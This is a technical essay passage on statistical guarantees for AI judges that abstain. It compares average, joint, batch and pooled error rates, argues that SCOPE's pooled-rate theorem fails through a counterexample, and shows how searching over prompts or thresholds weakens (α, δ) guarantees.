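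For the company's purposes, though, the joint rate is a weak target. With α = 0.10 and 500 labels, the rule allows 49 accepted and wrong pairs no matter how few pairs the judge accepts. A judge that accepted a tenth of all pairs and got them all wrong would satisfy the guarantee. The company could compensate by choosing a smaller α, such as 0.06 if it expects to accept 60 percent of pairs, but this works only if coverage is as expected.

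### Conformal alignment limits the batch rate

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) starts from a batch of outputs that a model has already produced, such as draft radiology reports, and selects those likely to match what an expert would have written. The method applies directly to a judge's verdicts. For each new pair, the company counts the labeled pairs on which the judge was wrong and at least as confident as it is on the new pair, adds 1, and divides by the number of labeled pairs plus 1. The result is a conformal p-value, which is small when the judge was seldom wrong with that much confidence.

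The company then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once. It sorts the m p-values in the batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most αr/m, and accepts the pairs with the r smallest p-values.

In the worked table, the judge was wrong on 22 of the 300 labeled pairs with confidence 0.70 or more. If 6,000 of 10,000 new pairs also reach 0.70, each of those has a p-value of at most 23/501, or 4.6 percent. The cutoff at position 6,000 is 0.10 × 6,000/10,000, or 6 percent, so the judge accepts at least those 6,000 pairs. Coverage is therefore at least 60 percent, compared with 20 percent under the (α, δ) procedure.

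Gui and colleagues prove that the batch rate is at most α if each new item is exchangeable with the calibration items, given the rest of the batch. Their formula divides the number of wrong selections by the number selected, and counts a batch with no selections as zero. The theorem bounds the average over batches, as they correctly say in their abstract, so a particular batch can have a higher rate. They therefore claim too much when they say, in describing the radiology example, that at least 99 percent of the selected reports, for instance, are certain to match.

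The company has to wait for a large batch to get anything close to an error rate among accepted verdicts. If it judges each pair as it arrives, every batch contains one pair, and the batch's wrong share is 1 if the judge accepts the pair and errs, and 0 otherwise. The batch rate then equals the joint rate, and the selection rule reduces to the one from conformal risk control.

### SCOPE claims to limit the pooled rate

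Badshah and colleagues aim to control the pooled rate, the quantity that users care about most. Their rule, which they take from Wang and colleagues, uses the fact that this rate is at most α exactly when the expected number of wrong accepted verdicts, minus α times the expected number of accepted verdicts, is at most zero. Each pair therefore gets a score: 1 − α if the judge accepts it and is wrong, −α if the judge accepts it and is right, and 0 if the judge abstains. They aim to keep the expected score for a new pair at or below zero.

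At a given threshold, let a be the number of accepted labeled pairs and k the number of disagreements among them. Their scores add up to k − αa. A new pair can add at most 1 − α, which is less than 1, so the rule demands that the labeled pairs leave room for it: k − αa ≤ −1. In other words,

k + 1 ≤ αa.

Among the thresholds that satisfy this, the company chooses the one that accepts the most pairs. In the worked table, with α = 0.10, the comparisons are 2 ≤ 4 at threshold 0.95, 6 ≤ 10 at 0.90, 16 ≤ 20 at 0.80 and 23 ≤ 30 at 0.70. All four pass, so the company uses 0.70 and accepts 60 percent of its pairs.

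Badshah and colleagues tested the rule on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. They split each set in half at random 1,000 times, each time calibrating on one half and measuring disagreement on the other. The table shows average coverage at α = 0.10, with the average disagreement rate among accepted pairs in brackets.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
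| MT-Bench | 24.6% (9.7%) | 50.4% (9.8%) | 50.2% (9.9%) | 54.3% (9.8%) |
| RewardBench | 59.4% (9.9%) | 89.2% (9.9%) | 98.3% (9.8%) | 93.5% (9.9%) |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% (9.9%) | 46.6% (9.7%) | 55.1% (9.9%) | 58.3% (9.9%) |

Every average is just below the limit. Without abstention, the same judges disagreed with people on 12 to 27 percent of pairs.

The paper also reports that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many pairs as a naive baseline, which tunes a threshold to the sample rate with no correction. The two methods also use different uncertainty scores. SCOPE uses a two-order score, while the baseline uses the raw token probability. If both used the same score and took the loosest threshold that passed, the baseline would accept at least as many pairs as SCOPE, because k ≤ αa is an easier condition than k + 1 ≤ αa. The extra coverage must therefore come from SCOPE's better score.

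### A judge for which the theorem fails

Theorem 2.1 in the SCOPE paper states that the pooled rate is at most α for any judge and any exchangeable data. A small example, which comes from neither paper, shows that the theorem is false.

Take again a judge whose confidence is a random number, and suppose that it disagrees with people 20 percent of the time at every threshold. The company sets α = 0.10 and labels 500 pairs. The ten most confident verdicts all agree with the labels with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The threshold that accepts exactly those ten then satisfies the rule, since 0 + 1 ≤ 0.10 × 10. The rule can also be satisfied with one disagreement among the first 20, two among the first 30, and so on. In all, the rule finds a threshold for about 16 percent of calibration sets.

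In those cases the judge accepts new pairs, and because its confidence carries no information about them, it is wrong on 20 percent. In the other 84 percent of cases it accepts none and so adds nothing to the pool. The pooled error rate is therefore exactly 20 percent, twice the limit, even though the pairs are independent draws from one population and every condition of the theorem holds.

The pooled rate rises to 50 percent if the judge guesses at random. Its ten most confident verdicts then all agree with the human labels in only about one in a thousand calibration sets, but whenever it does accept pairs, half of its verdicts are wrong.

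Only a rule that always abstains can keep the pooled rate below α for every population. If a rule sometimes lets a judge give verdicts, the labels that led it to do so could also have come from a population in which confidence is uninformative and the judge is wrong 90 percent of the time. Such labels would be very unlikely in that population but still possible, so the rule would occasionally accept pairs there, and 90 percent of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

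The joint rate and the batch rate avoid the problem because both count abstaining as zero disagreement. In the example with 20 percent disagreement, the batch rate for a large batch is 0.16 × 20 percent, or about 3 percent. The (α, δ) guarantee also avoids the problem because it allows failure on a share δ of calibration sets.

### The step that fails

The proof must show that a new pair's expected score is at most zero. Badshah and colleagues first show, in what they call the key exchangeability step, that this expected score at the chosen threshold equals the expected average score of all 501 pairs at that threshold. The scores of the 500 labeled pairs add up to −1 or less by construction, and the new pair adds less than 1, so the total, and therefore the average, is below zero.

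The equality would hold if the threshold depended on all 501 pairs alike, but it depends only on the 500 labeled pairs, so the new pair is not interchangeable with them. In the example, the company accepts the ten most confident labeled pairs because the judge happened to get them right. The new pair played no part in that choice, so the judge is no more likely than usual to get it right. Whenever the judge accepts the new pair, its expected score is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1, or +0.10, while the labeled pairs' scores add up to −1 or less.

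A valid exchange would treat each of the 501 pairs in turn as the new one and recompute the threshold from the other 500. Conformal risk control avoids the recomputation by using λ′, but this requires that the loss never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. SCOPE's score violates that condition, because a pair's score rises from −0.10 to 0 when a stricter threshold drops a pair that the judge got right.

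The warning appears in the literature that the SCOPE paper builds on. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition its algorithm can miss the target by almost any amount, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists the condition among the theorem's assumptions. Badshah and colleagues observe that a threshold can pass after a stricter one has failed, but they conclude only that the company should pick the loosest one that passes.

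They took the argument from Wang and colleagues, who make the same exchange and credit it to conformal risk control. Wang and colleagues also use it for a pair of models, where the first passes uncertain questions to the second and the rule searches over all combinations of two thresholds. Searching over so many combinations makes it more likely that one passes by chance. The step appears in both papers as published in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

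### Why the benchmark averages still look right

The faulty step does little harm when the threshold hardly depends on any single labeled pair. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) compares the threshold computed from all the pairs with the one computed after leaving out one pair. If switching between the two changes the average loss by at most β, the algorithm is β-stable, and its expected loss exceeds the target by at most β.

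An abstaining classifier is one of his main cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, he calibrated with 1,000 images and a target of 90 percent accuracy among accepted predictions. He estimated β at 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90 percent without the correction and just above it with the correction. The (α, δ) procedure from *Learn then Test* was much more conservative, and its accuracy varied more from one calibration set to another.

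SCOPE's experiments are in a similar regime. Each judge calibrates on 1,000 pairs and at α = 0.10 accepts between about 250 and 980 of them on average. The uncertainty score ranks the verdicts reasonably well, so the disagreement rate crosses 10 percent in a fairly narrow range of thresholds. A lucky run of agreements among the ten most confident pairs has almost no effect on the threshold the rule selects.

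On MT-Bench, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, the naive baseline accepted 56.6 percent of pairs, and 12.4 percent of those verdicts were wrong. With about 566 accepted calibration pairs, SCOPE's rule would have allowed 55 disagreements, compared with 56 under the naive condition. That difference is probably too small to have reduced the error to SCOPE's 9.8 percent by itself, so most of the improvement must be due to SCOPE's better score. On this benchmark, that score had a 78 percent chance of ranking a correct verdict above a wrong one, compared with 70 percent for the baseline's token probability.

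The experiments also measure error in a way that hides the problem. Wang and colleagues compute the share of accepted answers that are wrong in each split, dividing by 1 if none are accepted, and then average over splits. This gives the batch rate, but their theorem concerns the pooled rate. For the uninformative judge, the same method would give about 3 percent and appear to confirm the 10 percent limit, even though the pooled rate exceeds it.

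SCOPE's results at stricter limits show signs of the same difficulty. At α = 0.05, the rule allows only thresholds that accept at least 20 of the 1,000 labeled pairs, and such thresholds should accept about 2 percent or more of new pairs. But Qwen2.5-7B's average coverage on MT-Bench at this limit was 1.8 percent. The judge must therefore have abstained on every pair in some splits, and the average error across splits depends on how those splits are counted.

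### What a valid version looks like

Researchers have tried several ways to control the average of a loss that can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. The oldest, from *Conformal Risk Control*, replaces each pair's loss at a threshold with the highest loss it has there or at any stricter threshold. The resulting guarantee is valid but useless here, because the judge always abstains. A pair that the judge gets right has a loss of −α when accepted and 0 when dropped, so its highest loss is 0 and it no longer offsets wrong verdicts. The total loss then can't get low enough to meet the requirement.

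The stability approach keeps the credit. For an abstaining classifier, Angelopoulos derives a bound on accuracy among accepted predictions with an extra term of

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one item drops out. The printed bound needs a correction. His theorem limits the average loss over all items, accepted or not, so the extra term has to be divided by the share of items that the classifier accepts.

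The uninformative judge shows why. As the number of labels grows, the extra term shrinks toward zero, and the printed bound approaches 90 percent agreement while actual agreement stays at 80. The share of accepted pairs shrinks at the same pace, so dividing the extra term by that share removes the contradiction. For a judge that accepts half of all pairs, the division only doubles a small term. A company would have to estimate β by resampling its own labeled data, and Angelopoulos leaves it to future work to prove that this estimate is reliable.

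Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, assume instead that the company chooses from a finite list of m thresholds and that the items are independent draws. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss then exceeds α by at most

D = √(log(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n · log(2m))).

The excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. For this type of rule it can be of that order, so a better proof would not remove it in general.

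Adding α to SCOPE's score puts it between 0 and 1, so the bound applies. With 500 labels and five options (the four thresholds in the worked table and abstaining on everything), D is 5.8 percentage points. Dividing D by a coverage of 60 percent gives 9.7 points, so a company that asked for 10 percent could be sure only that the pooled rate is below about 20 percent. With 10,000 labels, it could be sure that the pooled rate is below about 12 percent.

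Aldirawi and colleagues also offer an exact version, which runs the rule at the stricter level α − D and requires the last option on the list to have an expected loss of at most α − D. An abstaining judge can't use this version because its last option is to abstain on everything, which has a loss of exactly α, more than the limit. The example of the uninformative judge implies the same thing, since it shows that no rule can control the pooled rate exactly.

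Conformal alignment comes closest to what SCOPE set out to do. It accepts every new pair above a threshold if k + 1 is at most α × 501 times the share of the new batch above that threshold, whereas SCOPE compares k + 1 with α times the number of labeled pairs above it. In the worked table, these bounds on k + 1 are 30.06 and 30 if 60 percent of the new pairs reach 0.70. The company could therefore keep its 60 percent coverage by counting accepted pairs in the new batch instead of among the labels, and Gui and colleagues have proved the resulting limit on the batch rate. The pooled rate will be close to the batch rate if the judge almost never abstains on a whole batch and its coverage is steady from week to week. The company can check both conditions without new labels.

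## Does it matter that one calibration set can be unlucky?

The company that labels 500 pairs once and the company that labels 500 a week disagree about whether a user may average over calibration sets that nobody drew. An average guarantee does this, unlike the (α, δ) guarantee.

The average guarantee can make sense even for the company that labels only once, because it does not know in advance which calibration set it will get. If every wrong verdict is equally harmful, it makes sense to keep the expected number of wrong verdicts low. The (α, δ) guarantee does not do that directly, because it treats a threshold with a disagreement rate of 10.1 percent as the same failure as one with 60 percent. But some harm does not grow in proportion to the number of errors. If a company advertises a leaderboard with 90 percent human agreement and the claim is false, it can't defend the claim by pointing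 to other calibration sets it might have drawn.

### What δ means after the draw

Once the company has its labels and has chosen λ = 0.90, as in the worked table, the disagreement rate at that threshold is fixed but unknown. The 90 percent in the guarantee describes the procedure that chose the threshold.

When the procedure returns a threshold, the chance that the threshold is bad can be well above δ. Suppose a hundred companies, each with its own judge and log, run the procedure with α = δ = 0.10. Ninety have judges so poor that every threshold on the list is bad. The other ten have good judges, and the procedure always finds them a safe threshold. Among the ninety, we can expect up to nine to pass a bad threshold by luck. If nine do, nineteen companies hold a threshold, and nine of those thresholds are bad. The guarantee has held for every company, since none had more than a 10 percent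 chance of ending up with a bad threshold. But a company that knows only that it is one of the nineteen has a 9 in 19 chance of holding a bad one. It could work this out only if it knew how common good judges are, and a distribution-free guarantee makes no assumption about that.

δ also does not mean that the judge does well on 90 percent of days, because the threshold is the same every day. As long as the log does not change, a bad threshold has a true disagreement rate above the limit every day. A good threshold will still have bad days. If its true rate is exactly 10 percent and the judge accepts 100 pairs a day, more than ten verdicts will disagree with the human ones on about 42 percent of days. These daily fluctuations even out over a year, but the error from an unlucky calibration set persists. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023)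 proves that, for conformal methods, as the number of new items grows, the observed success rate settles at a value that depends on the calibration set and may differ from the target.

### Converting one promise into the other

At the same α, neither guarantee implies the other. Take an average guarantee first, and suppose that the disagreement rate, averaged over calibration sets, is at most 0.10. (A set that makes the judge abstain on everything counts as zero.) Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be large:

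P(R(λ̂) ≥ t) ≤ E[R(λ̂)] / t.

With an average of 0.10 and t = 0.20, the limit is one half, so up to half of all calibration sets may lead to a disagreement rate of 20 percent or more. If the company wants a rate that holds for 90 percent of sets, t has to be 1, which guarantees only that the judge is wrong at most 100 percent of the time. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies the same inequality to inputs instead of calibration sets and notes that it becomes uninformative when one asks for a high probability of success.

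In the other direction, the average can be as high as (1 − δ)α + δ, by the same reasoning that gave 23.5 percent for α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1. For α = δ = 0.1, this is 19 percent. A company can still get from one guarantee to the other by setting a stricter target than it needs.

| Guarantee the company has | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Average rate at most 0.10 | A rate of 0.20 or more for at most half of calibration sets |
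| α = δ = 0.10 | Average rate at most 0.19 |
| Average rate at most 0.01 | α = δ = 0.10 |
| α = δ = 0.05 | Average rate at most 0.0975 |

The stricter versions need more accepted pairs. Even with no disagreements, the test requires 59 at α = δ = 0.05, compared with 22 at 0.10. The figure of 0.19 does not apply to the pooled rate, which can be as high as 100 percent if the judge accepts pairs only after unlucky calibration sets.

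### How far off an unlucky set can be

These conversions allow for the worst. For a specific method one can often say much more, and statisticians have worked this out for conformal prediction. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, asked how often the calibration set leads to an error rate above the target. He studied the simplest kind of conformal method, now usually called split conformal, which fits the model on one set of data and calibrates it on another. He found that it meets an (α, δ) guarantee automatically, at a slightly higher error rate. With n calibration items and probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most

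α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The previous section's rule for limiting the joint rate, the chance that a pair is accepted and wrong, is a split conformal method. Each pair's score is the judge's confidence if the verdict is wrong and zero if it is right, so a pair is accepted and wrong exactly when its score reaches the threshold. Vovk's bound therefore applies, and with 500 labels and δ = 0.10 it adds 4.8 points to the target rate. For at least nine calibration sets in ten, a company that asked for a joint rate of 10 percent gets at most 14.8 percent.

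This bound is loose. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves a tighter one that accounts for α and adds 3.6 points for the same numbers. The spread can also be computed exactly when the scores have no ties, because *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the distribution of the error rate over calibration sets for that case. In this example, the joint rate is above 10 percent for about 48 percent of calibration sets, but above 11.7 percent for only one in ten. An average guarantee of this sort misses its target nearly half the time, usually by very little. To miss it only one time in ten, the company can allow about 40 accepted and wrong pairs among the 500 instead of 49.

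Other average guarantees allow worse results from an unlucky calibration set. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe a worst case in which a method always errs after a share α of calibration sets and never errs after the rest, so its average error rate is exactly α, as promised. They prove that two well-known conformal methods, which use the same data to fit the model and to calibrate it, can come close to this worst case if the model-fitting algorithm is badly behaved. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee against unlucky calibration sets for these methods. It doesn't imply that a user with 500 labels should expect trouble, because its lower bound on the probability of a nearly worst-case set, α − 6√(ln n / n), is above zero at α = 0.10 only for more than about 38,000 items. However, Bian and Barber also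 report simulations in which the error rate varies widely from one training set to the next when the fitting algorithm is unstable.

An abstaining judge whose confidence score is fixed beforehand avoids that problem, but luck can still affect the disagreement rate among accepted pairs, which is the rate its users care about. The effect is larger when the judge accepts fewer pairs. If the true rate is 10 percent, the sample rate is typically off by about 1.7 percentage points with 300 accepted pairs and 4.2 points with 50. For the judge with uninformative confidence in the previous section, every calibration set that let it accept anything led to a disagreement rate of twice the target. The (α, δ) guarantee is therefore most useful to a company whose judge abstains on most pairs, although such a company will also find the test hardest to pass.

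### A thousand random splits

Jung and colleagues tested their guarantee the same way the sample-rate method was tested, on 1,000 random splits of each dataset. With δ at 0.1, at least 90 percent of runs should reach the target agreement on the held-out pairs. Besides the summaries (TL;DR) and Chatbot Arena, they used Auto-J, a smaller benchmark for testing AI judges that also allows ties. It had 392 calibration labels instead of 500. In the table, the cascade is their full method with three judges, and the comparison is GPT-4-turbo alone with a threshold chosen by the sample rate.

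| Dataset | Target agreement | Cascade: success | Cascade: coverage | Sample rate only: success | Sample rate only: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 90.8% | 55.7% | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 91.0% | 63.2% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 90.2% | 42.6% | 56.5% | 42.9% |

*Results from Jung and colleagues, over 1,000 random splits of each dataset.*

Choosing the threshold by the sample rate alone succeeds about half the time, because the rule stops where the sample rate reaches the limit, and the true rate there is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Coverage is almost as high with the guarantee as without it, but the figures compare a cascade of three judges with GPT-4-turbo alone. The cascade accepts pairs that GPT-4-turbo would have left to people, and this makes up for the stricter test.

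A success rate of this kind estimates the outer probability in the guarantee, which is the share of calibration sets that lead to a good threshold. This is more informative than the average error that most conformal papers, including SCOPE, report. Vovk makes the related point that cross-validation, which also splits the data repeatedly, estimates the average error well but the error after one particular training set poorly.

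The estimate is also subject to error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that results in such experiments fluctuate because the calibration set, the test set and the number of runs are all finite. If the runs were independent, the error from using only 1,000 of them would be about one percentage point in either direction for a success rate near 90 percent. The three success rates in the table are therefore compatible with a true rate of exactly 90 percent, and the differences between them mean little.

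A finite test set can make a good threshold look bad, as in the results of Jin and colleagues, or a bad one look good. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that, for split conformal methods, this extra scatter biases the estimate of δ. Each run of the Chatbot Arena experiment had about 4,700 test pairs and accepted roughly 3,000. With a fresh test set every time, the measured agreement would scatter by about 0.65 points around the true figure.

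Jung and colleagues reused the same roughly 5,200 pairs in all 1,000 runs, so they did not have fresh test sets. Each run tested on the pairs not used for calibration, so at any threshold the measured agreement changes by only about 0.2 points from run to run. This makes the scoring look more precise than it is. The 5,200 pairs are themselves a sample of what chatbot users ask and prefer, and their agreement rate may differ by about 0.6 points from the rate in the wider population. Every run shares this error, so more splits would not reduce it. Strictly, the experiment shows how the method behaves when those 5,200 pairs are the whole population.

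The success rate also depends on how a run is counted when the judge abstains on everything. Such a run meets the guarantee. But Jung and colleagues reported 0.0 percent coverage and a 0.0 percent success rate for Mistral-7B alone on Chatbot Arena, with the threshold set by the sample rate, which suggests they counted such runs as failures. If so, a success rate can be below 1 − δ even when the theorem holds, and anyone comparing methods should check how these runs were counted.

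### Agreement closer to the target than the rule allows

The conference submission of *Trust or Escalate* also gives the average, lowest and highest agreement over the 1,000 runs. On Chatbot Arena with a target of 85 percent, the average was 86.2 percent, the lowest 84.3 and the highest 87.3. Another table in the paper gives the average for the same setting as 85.8 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rule for choosing thresholds. The calculation that follows is not in the paper.

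The theorem's strict test allows at most 36 disagreements among 300 accepted pairs when α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, or 12 percent. At a coverage of 63.2 percent, the judge accepts about 316 of the 500 calibration pairs, and the limit is 38 disagreements, again 12 percent. So in a typical run, the judge must agree with people on at least 88 percent of the accepted calibration pairs. Yet average agreement on the test pairs was about two points lower, and none of the 1,000 runs reached 88 percent there.

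Some drop is natural, since the calibration sample tends to overstate the judge's agreement at the threshold the procedure picks, but this effect appears too small to explain the reported drop. Consider the first threshold, in the order of testing, at which the true agreement is 87.3 percent or lower. A run can end there or further down only if that threshold passes. With 316 accepted pairs and a true disagreement rate of 12.7 percent, the chance of seeing 38 or fewer disagreements is about 40 percent. Therefore at least 60 percent of runs should either end with a true agreement above 87.3 percent or abstain on everything. Few can have abstained on everything if 91 percent of runs succeeded with a coverage of 63.2 percent. But according to the published range, no run exceeded 87.3 percent, and a scatter of 0.2 points in the scoring is too small to account for that.

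The conclusion does not depend much on the number of accepted pairs. Even if the judge had accepted all 500, the chance of passing at that threshold would be 56 percent, so more than four runs in ten should still have ended above the highest value reported.

Accounting for the cascade widens the gap, because each of the three judges has to pass at an error level of 0.033 instead of 0.1. On average, Mistral-7B gave 23.7 percent of the accepted verdicts in this experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo 58.8 percent and GPT-4-turbo 17.5 percent. For the 316 accepted calibration pairs, that is about 75, 186 and 55. The rule allows 5, 18 and 3 disagreements respectively, which is 26 in total, or 8 percent. The agreement rate on the test pairs should then be somewhere around 90 percent.

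The other two datasets have the same pattern, even by the more lenient standard of a single judge. On the summaries, where the target is 90 percent, the rule requires more than 92 percent agreement on the accepted calibration pairs, and the reported average on test pairs was 90.9 percent. On Auto-J, where the target is 80 percent, the rule requires more than 84 percent, and the reported average was 82.1 percent and the highest value 83.3 percent.

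So the reported averages are inconsistent with the stated rule, and the published numbers are not enough to determine why. The mismatch does not affect the theorem, whose proof does not use the experiments, but it does weaken the experiments as confirmation of the theorem. A rule this strict should have produced average agreement about three points above an 85 percent target. A company that applies it as written should expect more agreement than Jung and colleagues report, and probably less coverage.

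## Does choosing among thresholds, judges and prompts undo the guarantee?

The error level δ covers one procedure, planned before anyone sees the labels. In the worked table, the plan was to test one judge with one prompt at four thresholds in a fixed order, and δ = 0.10 capped the chance that the plan would end on a bad threshold. A company that dislikes the result and tries another prompt on the same 500 labels has started a second plan, which adds its own chance, up to 10 percent, of ending on a bad threshold.

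Suppose a team sets δ at 10 percent, tries ten prompts and keeps any that pass, but every threshold for every prompt misses the target. If the ten tests were independent, at least one would pass with probability up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The tests share the same labels, so they are not independent. If all ten prompts produced identical verdicts, they would amount to a single test, and the probability would be at most 10 percent. Prompts for one judge tend to go wrong on the same pairs, so the real figure should usually lie between these two, although the theorem alone would allow up to ten times δ.

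The chance of a false pass also depends on how far the prompts' true disagreement rates exceed α. With 100 accepted pairs and α = 0.10, a prompt passes if it has at most five disagreements. A prompt whose true rate is barely above 10 percent passes about 5.8 percent of the time, and at least one of ten independent prompts like this passes 45 percent of the time. At a true rate of 12 percent, these figures drop to 1.5 and 14 percent. Trying many prompts is therefore most likely to mislead a company when all its judges are slightly too weak.

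### Drawing new labels until one set passes

The company could instead buy 500 fresh labels after each failure, which makes the attempts independent. A judge that is too weak at every threshold could then have a 52 percent chance of passing within seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷), and any threshold at which it passed would be bad. Someone who sees only the last set of labels cannot tell that the judge failed on the earlier sets.

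In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) shows that, in general, if a procedure returns a threshold with probability P, the chance that a returned threshold is bad can be as high as δ/P. He simulated scores that predict whether a language model's reasoning has reached the right answer, with 20,000 calibration draws in each setting. In one setting, the procedure returned a threshold in 56 percent of draws, and only 0.3 percent of those thresholds were bad. In another, with 78 labels and a strict target, it returned one in 0.4 percent of draws, and 69 percent of those were bad. Counting abstentions, at most 0.3 percent of all draws failed, far below the permitted 10 percent. A user who redraws until a threshold passes discards the abstentions that made the procedure valid. In nearly all simulated settings, the typical bad threshold exceeded the target by only 4 to 12 percent of its value,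 so a limit of 10 percent became roughly 11 percent.

A company that expects to need several attempts can divide δ among them beforehand, for instance by allotting 0.05 to the first and halving the amount each time. The total then never exceeds 0.10, however many attempts it makes. At α = 0.10, a judge with a perfect record needs 29 accepted pairs on the first attempt, 36 on the second and 42 on the third. The same method works for a company that keeps its old labels and adds to them. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classifiers, tests calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images, each contained in the next, and counts every size as a separate set of tests.

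### Two thresholds and up to a million pairs

Badshah and colleagues encountered the problem of choice in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. Their true-or-false judge first answers from memory, and the verdict counts if its uncertainty is at or below a threshold t₁. Otherwise the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. The second verdict counts if its uncertainty is at or below t₂, and otherwise the judge abstains. Uncertainty here is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False", and it is highest when the two probabilities are equal.

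The stated guarantee applies to a fixed pair of thresholds. With these fixed, an item's route depends only on its question and answer. Errors among accepted items are therefore independent and have the same probability, so the Clopper–Pearson bound holds with probability 1 − δ. This part of the proof is sound, provided the search results do not change.

The deployed pair of thresholds is chosen by a search that the bound does not account for. The algorithm computes the bound for every pair of uncertainty values seen in the calibration data and keeps the passing pair that accepts the most items. With 1,000 calibration items there can be a million pairs, each tested at the full δ of 0.05. For a single threshold, the paper's rule also requires every stricter threshold to pass, but the search over pairs drops that requirement. Badshah and colleagues nevertheless say in the abstract that the guarantee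 carries over to the two-threshold method. In an appendix, they concede that "certifying the selected pair requires accounting for this search".

Their conservative variant accounts for it with the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of pairs so that the chances of failure add up to at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and a million pairs, a judge with no errors needs 160 accepted items to certify a 10 percent limit, compared with 29 without the correction. If the judge accepts all 1,000 calibration items, it may make about 52 errors rather than 84. Strictly, the proof should also leave out the items whose scores serve as thresholds, as Balaji does for a single threshold, but this hardly matters with 1,000 items.

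The table compares the variants when Qwen3-8B both answers and judges. The figures are averages over 100 random splits of 2,000 questions from each dataset.

| Error limit α | | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Uncorrected: coverage | 63% | 2% | 87% | 4% |
| | Uncorrected: error rate | 8% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| | Bonferroni: coverage | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | Uncorrected: coverage | 91% | 24% | 100% | 49% |
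| | Uncorrected: error rate | 14% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| | Bonferroni: coverage | 64% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| 20% | Uncorrected: coverage | 100% | 82% | 100% | 74% |
| | Uncorrected: error rate | 16% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| | Bonferroni: coverage | 93% | 5% | 100% | 30% |

For the Bonferroni variant, Badshah and colleagues report that the error rate is within the limit but give no figures. They say the correction removes little coverage on the two easier datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. That is true at a 20 percent error limit, which the judge could meet while accepting every item. At 10 percent, where it has to abstain on some items, the correction removes almost all coverage on both datasets.

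### The reply that uncorrected searches work in practice

Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected search for their main results because they find that it keeps the average error at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of answering model, judge and dataset. They also note that neighboring thresholds accept almost the same items, so a million pairs give far fewer than a million independent chances of passing by luck. They expect a sharper correction to give coverage much closer to the uncorrected figures than to the Bonferroni ones, which is plausible, but they do not construct one.

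The experiments support a weaker claim than the guarantee. Under the guarantee, at least 95 percent of calibration sets lead to an error rate within the limit, but the reported figures are averages over splits. Badshah and colleagues report a scatter of one to two points between splits. If the error rates follow a bell curve around 13 percent, about 2 percent of splits exceed a 15 percent limit when the scatter is one point, which would meet the guarantee. With the same average and a scatter of two points, about 16 percent exceed it, which would not.

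The published averages also show an effect of searching over thresholds. At α = 0.10, the test never accepts a pair of thresholds with an error rate above 8.4 percent on accepted calibration items, and the limit is lower when the judge accepts fewer items. Yet in six of the 16 combinations with answers from Qwen3-8B, the average error on held-out items rounds to 9 percent, so it was at least 8.5 percent. When Llama-3.1-8B judged NQ-Open, it accepted 20 percent of items on average, and a split with 200 accepted items could pass with at most 12 errors, or 6 percent. The held-out error there was also 9 percent. Roughly half of such a gap comes from splitting one fixed pool, because a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves more errors in the test half. The rest arises because the search favors pairs that happened to do well on the calibration items. The Clopper–Pearson bound left enough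 margin to absorb the gap on average for these judges and these questions, whose labels came from another language model. A judge with less informative uncertainty scores could use up more of the margin.

Counting the splits that meet the target, as Jung and colleagues did, is a more direct test. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, did the same for judges that block or allow messages to an AI system, where the error is a missed attack. They redrew their data 50 times at each of two limits, 20 and 30 percent. The procedure abstained once, and in the other 99 runs the chosen prompt stayed within its limit. However, their method corrects for its search, and it is cautious, with average miss rates of 9 and 15 percent against those limits.

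### What each remedy costs

For the company with 500 labeled pairs, a remedy reduces the number of disagreements the test allows. The table assumes α = δ = 0.10 and a threshold that accepts 60 percent of pairs.

| What the company does | Accepted labeled pairs | Disagreements allowed | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests one prompt, planned in advance | 300 | 22 | 7.3% |
| Picks the best of ten prompts on 200 labels, calibrates it on the other 300 | 180 | 12 | 6.7% |
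| Tests ten prompts on all 500 labels with Bonferroni | 300 | 18 | 6.0% |
| Searches a million threshold pairs with Bonferroni | 300 | 6 | 2.0% |

Using fresh labels carries a slightly smaller penalty than Bonferroni here, and it allows any amount of experimentation beforehand, including rewriting prompts after reading the judge's mistakes. The drawbacks are a smaller calibration set and a choice of prompt based on only 200 labels. If the winner fails on the 300 fresh labels and the company then tries the runner-up, those labels are no longer fresh.

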